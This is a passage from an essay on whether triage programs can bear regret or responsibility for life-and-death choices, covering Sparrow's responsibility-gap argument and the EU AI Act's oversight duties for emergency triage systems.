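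Wang asks what we would think of a young man who had to choose between caring for his mother and joining the fight against the Nazis, and who found the choice easy. We would suspect something was wrong with him. Feeling nothing is evidence that a person hasn't understood what was at stake, and someone like that may well choose badly next time. A program that added up survivors would have no difficulty with a life-or-death choice either, but that is weaker evidence about a program, because we can check its choices directly on thousands of past cases.

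Regret also leads people to act. Suppose an officer treats a man with a chest wound first, and a woman with a crushed leg dies while waiting. If the officer regrets this, she may tell the woman's family what happened, ask whether another crew could have come sooner and argue for more ambulances. A program could do part of this. It could record that it had left the woman waiting, send the next free crew to her and flag her death for review. It could also draft a letter to her family, though many families would be insulted to learn that a program had written it.

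It isn't obvious that we should want more regret than that. In *Sophie's Choice*, a novel that Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld discuss, a camp official forces a mother to choose between her children, and she eventually kills herself. Rescuers who make the right choice can also suffer for years, and a rescuer still grieving for the last patient may not think clearly about the next. The families may want somebody to feel regret, but that person doesn't have to be the one who decided the order of treatment.

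The philosopher Robert Sparrow would resist dividing the work like this. In *Why Machines Cannot Be Moral* (2021), he argues that a dilemma is a problem for a particular person, not just a question anybody could answer for her. On this view, the possibility of remorse is part of what makes a decision serious, and a machine that can't feel remorse only imitates ethics. That may well be true of Jim, who has to live with having killed a man. It fits triage officers less well, because their profession tries to make their decisions as impersonal as possible. If two officers on the same shift would send the ambulance to different patients, the service usually treats this as a fault in its training.

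### Who answers for the death

Sparrow's more influential argument is about blame. In *Killer Robots* (2007), he claimed that fighting a war justly requires somebody to be responsible for the deaths in it, and that an autonomous weapon leaves three candidates:

- The programmers, who could not predict what the machine would do once it began to choose for itself.
- The commander, who sent it but did not control its choice of targets.
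- The machine, which nobody can punish, because it cannot suffer.

Sparrow thinks it would be unfair to blame the programmers or the commander and pointless to blame the machine. He concludes that using such weapons is wrong because nobody is responsible for what they do.

People can be responsible for running a risk without being able to predict whom it will harm, even where a triage program seems to create the same gap. If the program wrongly sends a patient to the back of the queue and she dies, the programmers can say that they never saw her, and the doctors that they followed the program. But if the hospital knew from testing that the program wrongly delays 2% of urgent patients and used it anyway, it accepted those delays and should be able to say why. It would owe the same explanation for a paper protocol with the same error rate. When a paramedic correctly follows START and a patient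 dies because the cut-off was wrong for that patient, the people who chose the protocol have to answer for the cut-off.

Nida-Rümelin reaches a similar conclusion from the opposite side of the debate. He denies that machines think, so he also denies that people can pass responsibility to them. In his view, digital technology makes us responsible for more.

The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* is more hopeful about the machine itself. It argues that military robots will sometimes make mistakes, so engineers should want them to respond appropriately to blame. One purpose of blame is to make a mistake less likely to happen again, and a program that learns from complaints could serve that purpose, but the dead patient's family may want more than a change to the program.

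Choosing patients by lottery doesn't remove responsibility. Wang notes that randomising cuts the link between an agent's internal states and its choice, which partly releases the agent from accountability. Whoever decided to use the lottery or put the wrong patients into it is still accountable.

Whether someone can be held responsible for a choice is separate from whether the choice is good. Suppose officers treat the wrong patient first in 8 of every 100 emergencies and a program does so in 4. Having someone to blame doesn't change either figure, and it would be little comfort to the four extra patients who were wrongly made to wait. In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2016) defend the use of autonomous weapons against Sparrow's criticism, partly by arguing that responsibility is not the crucial moral question.

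Over time, though, responsibility can affect the quality of choices. A hospital manager who may have to explain deaths to a court has a strong reason to look for the program's mistakes. If nobody has to explain them, deaths may rise from 4 to 6 without anyone noticing.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, treats triage as a matter of oversight and responsibility. Its list of high-risk uses includes "emergency healthcare patient triage systems" and systems that assess emergency calls or decide which calls get an ambulance, fire engine or police car first. The Act does not ban these systems or say which patient should come first.

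The supplier of a high-risk system must manage its risks, use suitable data, document how it works, ensure that it keeps logs automatically and test its accuracy. The supplier must also design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, watch for their own tendency to trust it too much, override its output and stop it.

A hospital that uses the system must give this job to people with the necessary training and authority. It must also monitor the system, keep the logs and tell patients that it is using AI to help make decisions about them. Public hospitals have to assess the likely effect on fundamental rights before they start using it. In many cases, a patient harmed by a decision based on the system's output can demand an explanation of the system's role. The Act therefore gives families somebody to ask about the decision, whether or not the program made a moral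 judgement.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force in July postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including triage, and from 2 August 2028 for AI that is high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as some medical devices. The Act doesn't cover systems built only for military use, so an army could give its medics a triage program without meeting any of these requirements.

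The duty of oversight will be hardest to meet in the emergencies where hospitals most need a program's help. If the program ranks 40 casualties and the doctor in charge has 90 seconds to check the list, she has just over two seconds for each person. She could legally override any ranking, but she would rarely have time to find a reason to. It would be unfair to make her answer for the whole list when other people chose what the program maximises, tested it and decided how many doctors would be on duty that night.
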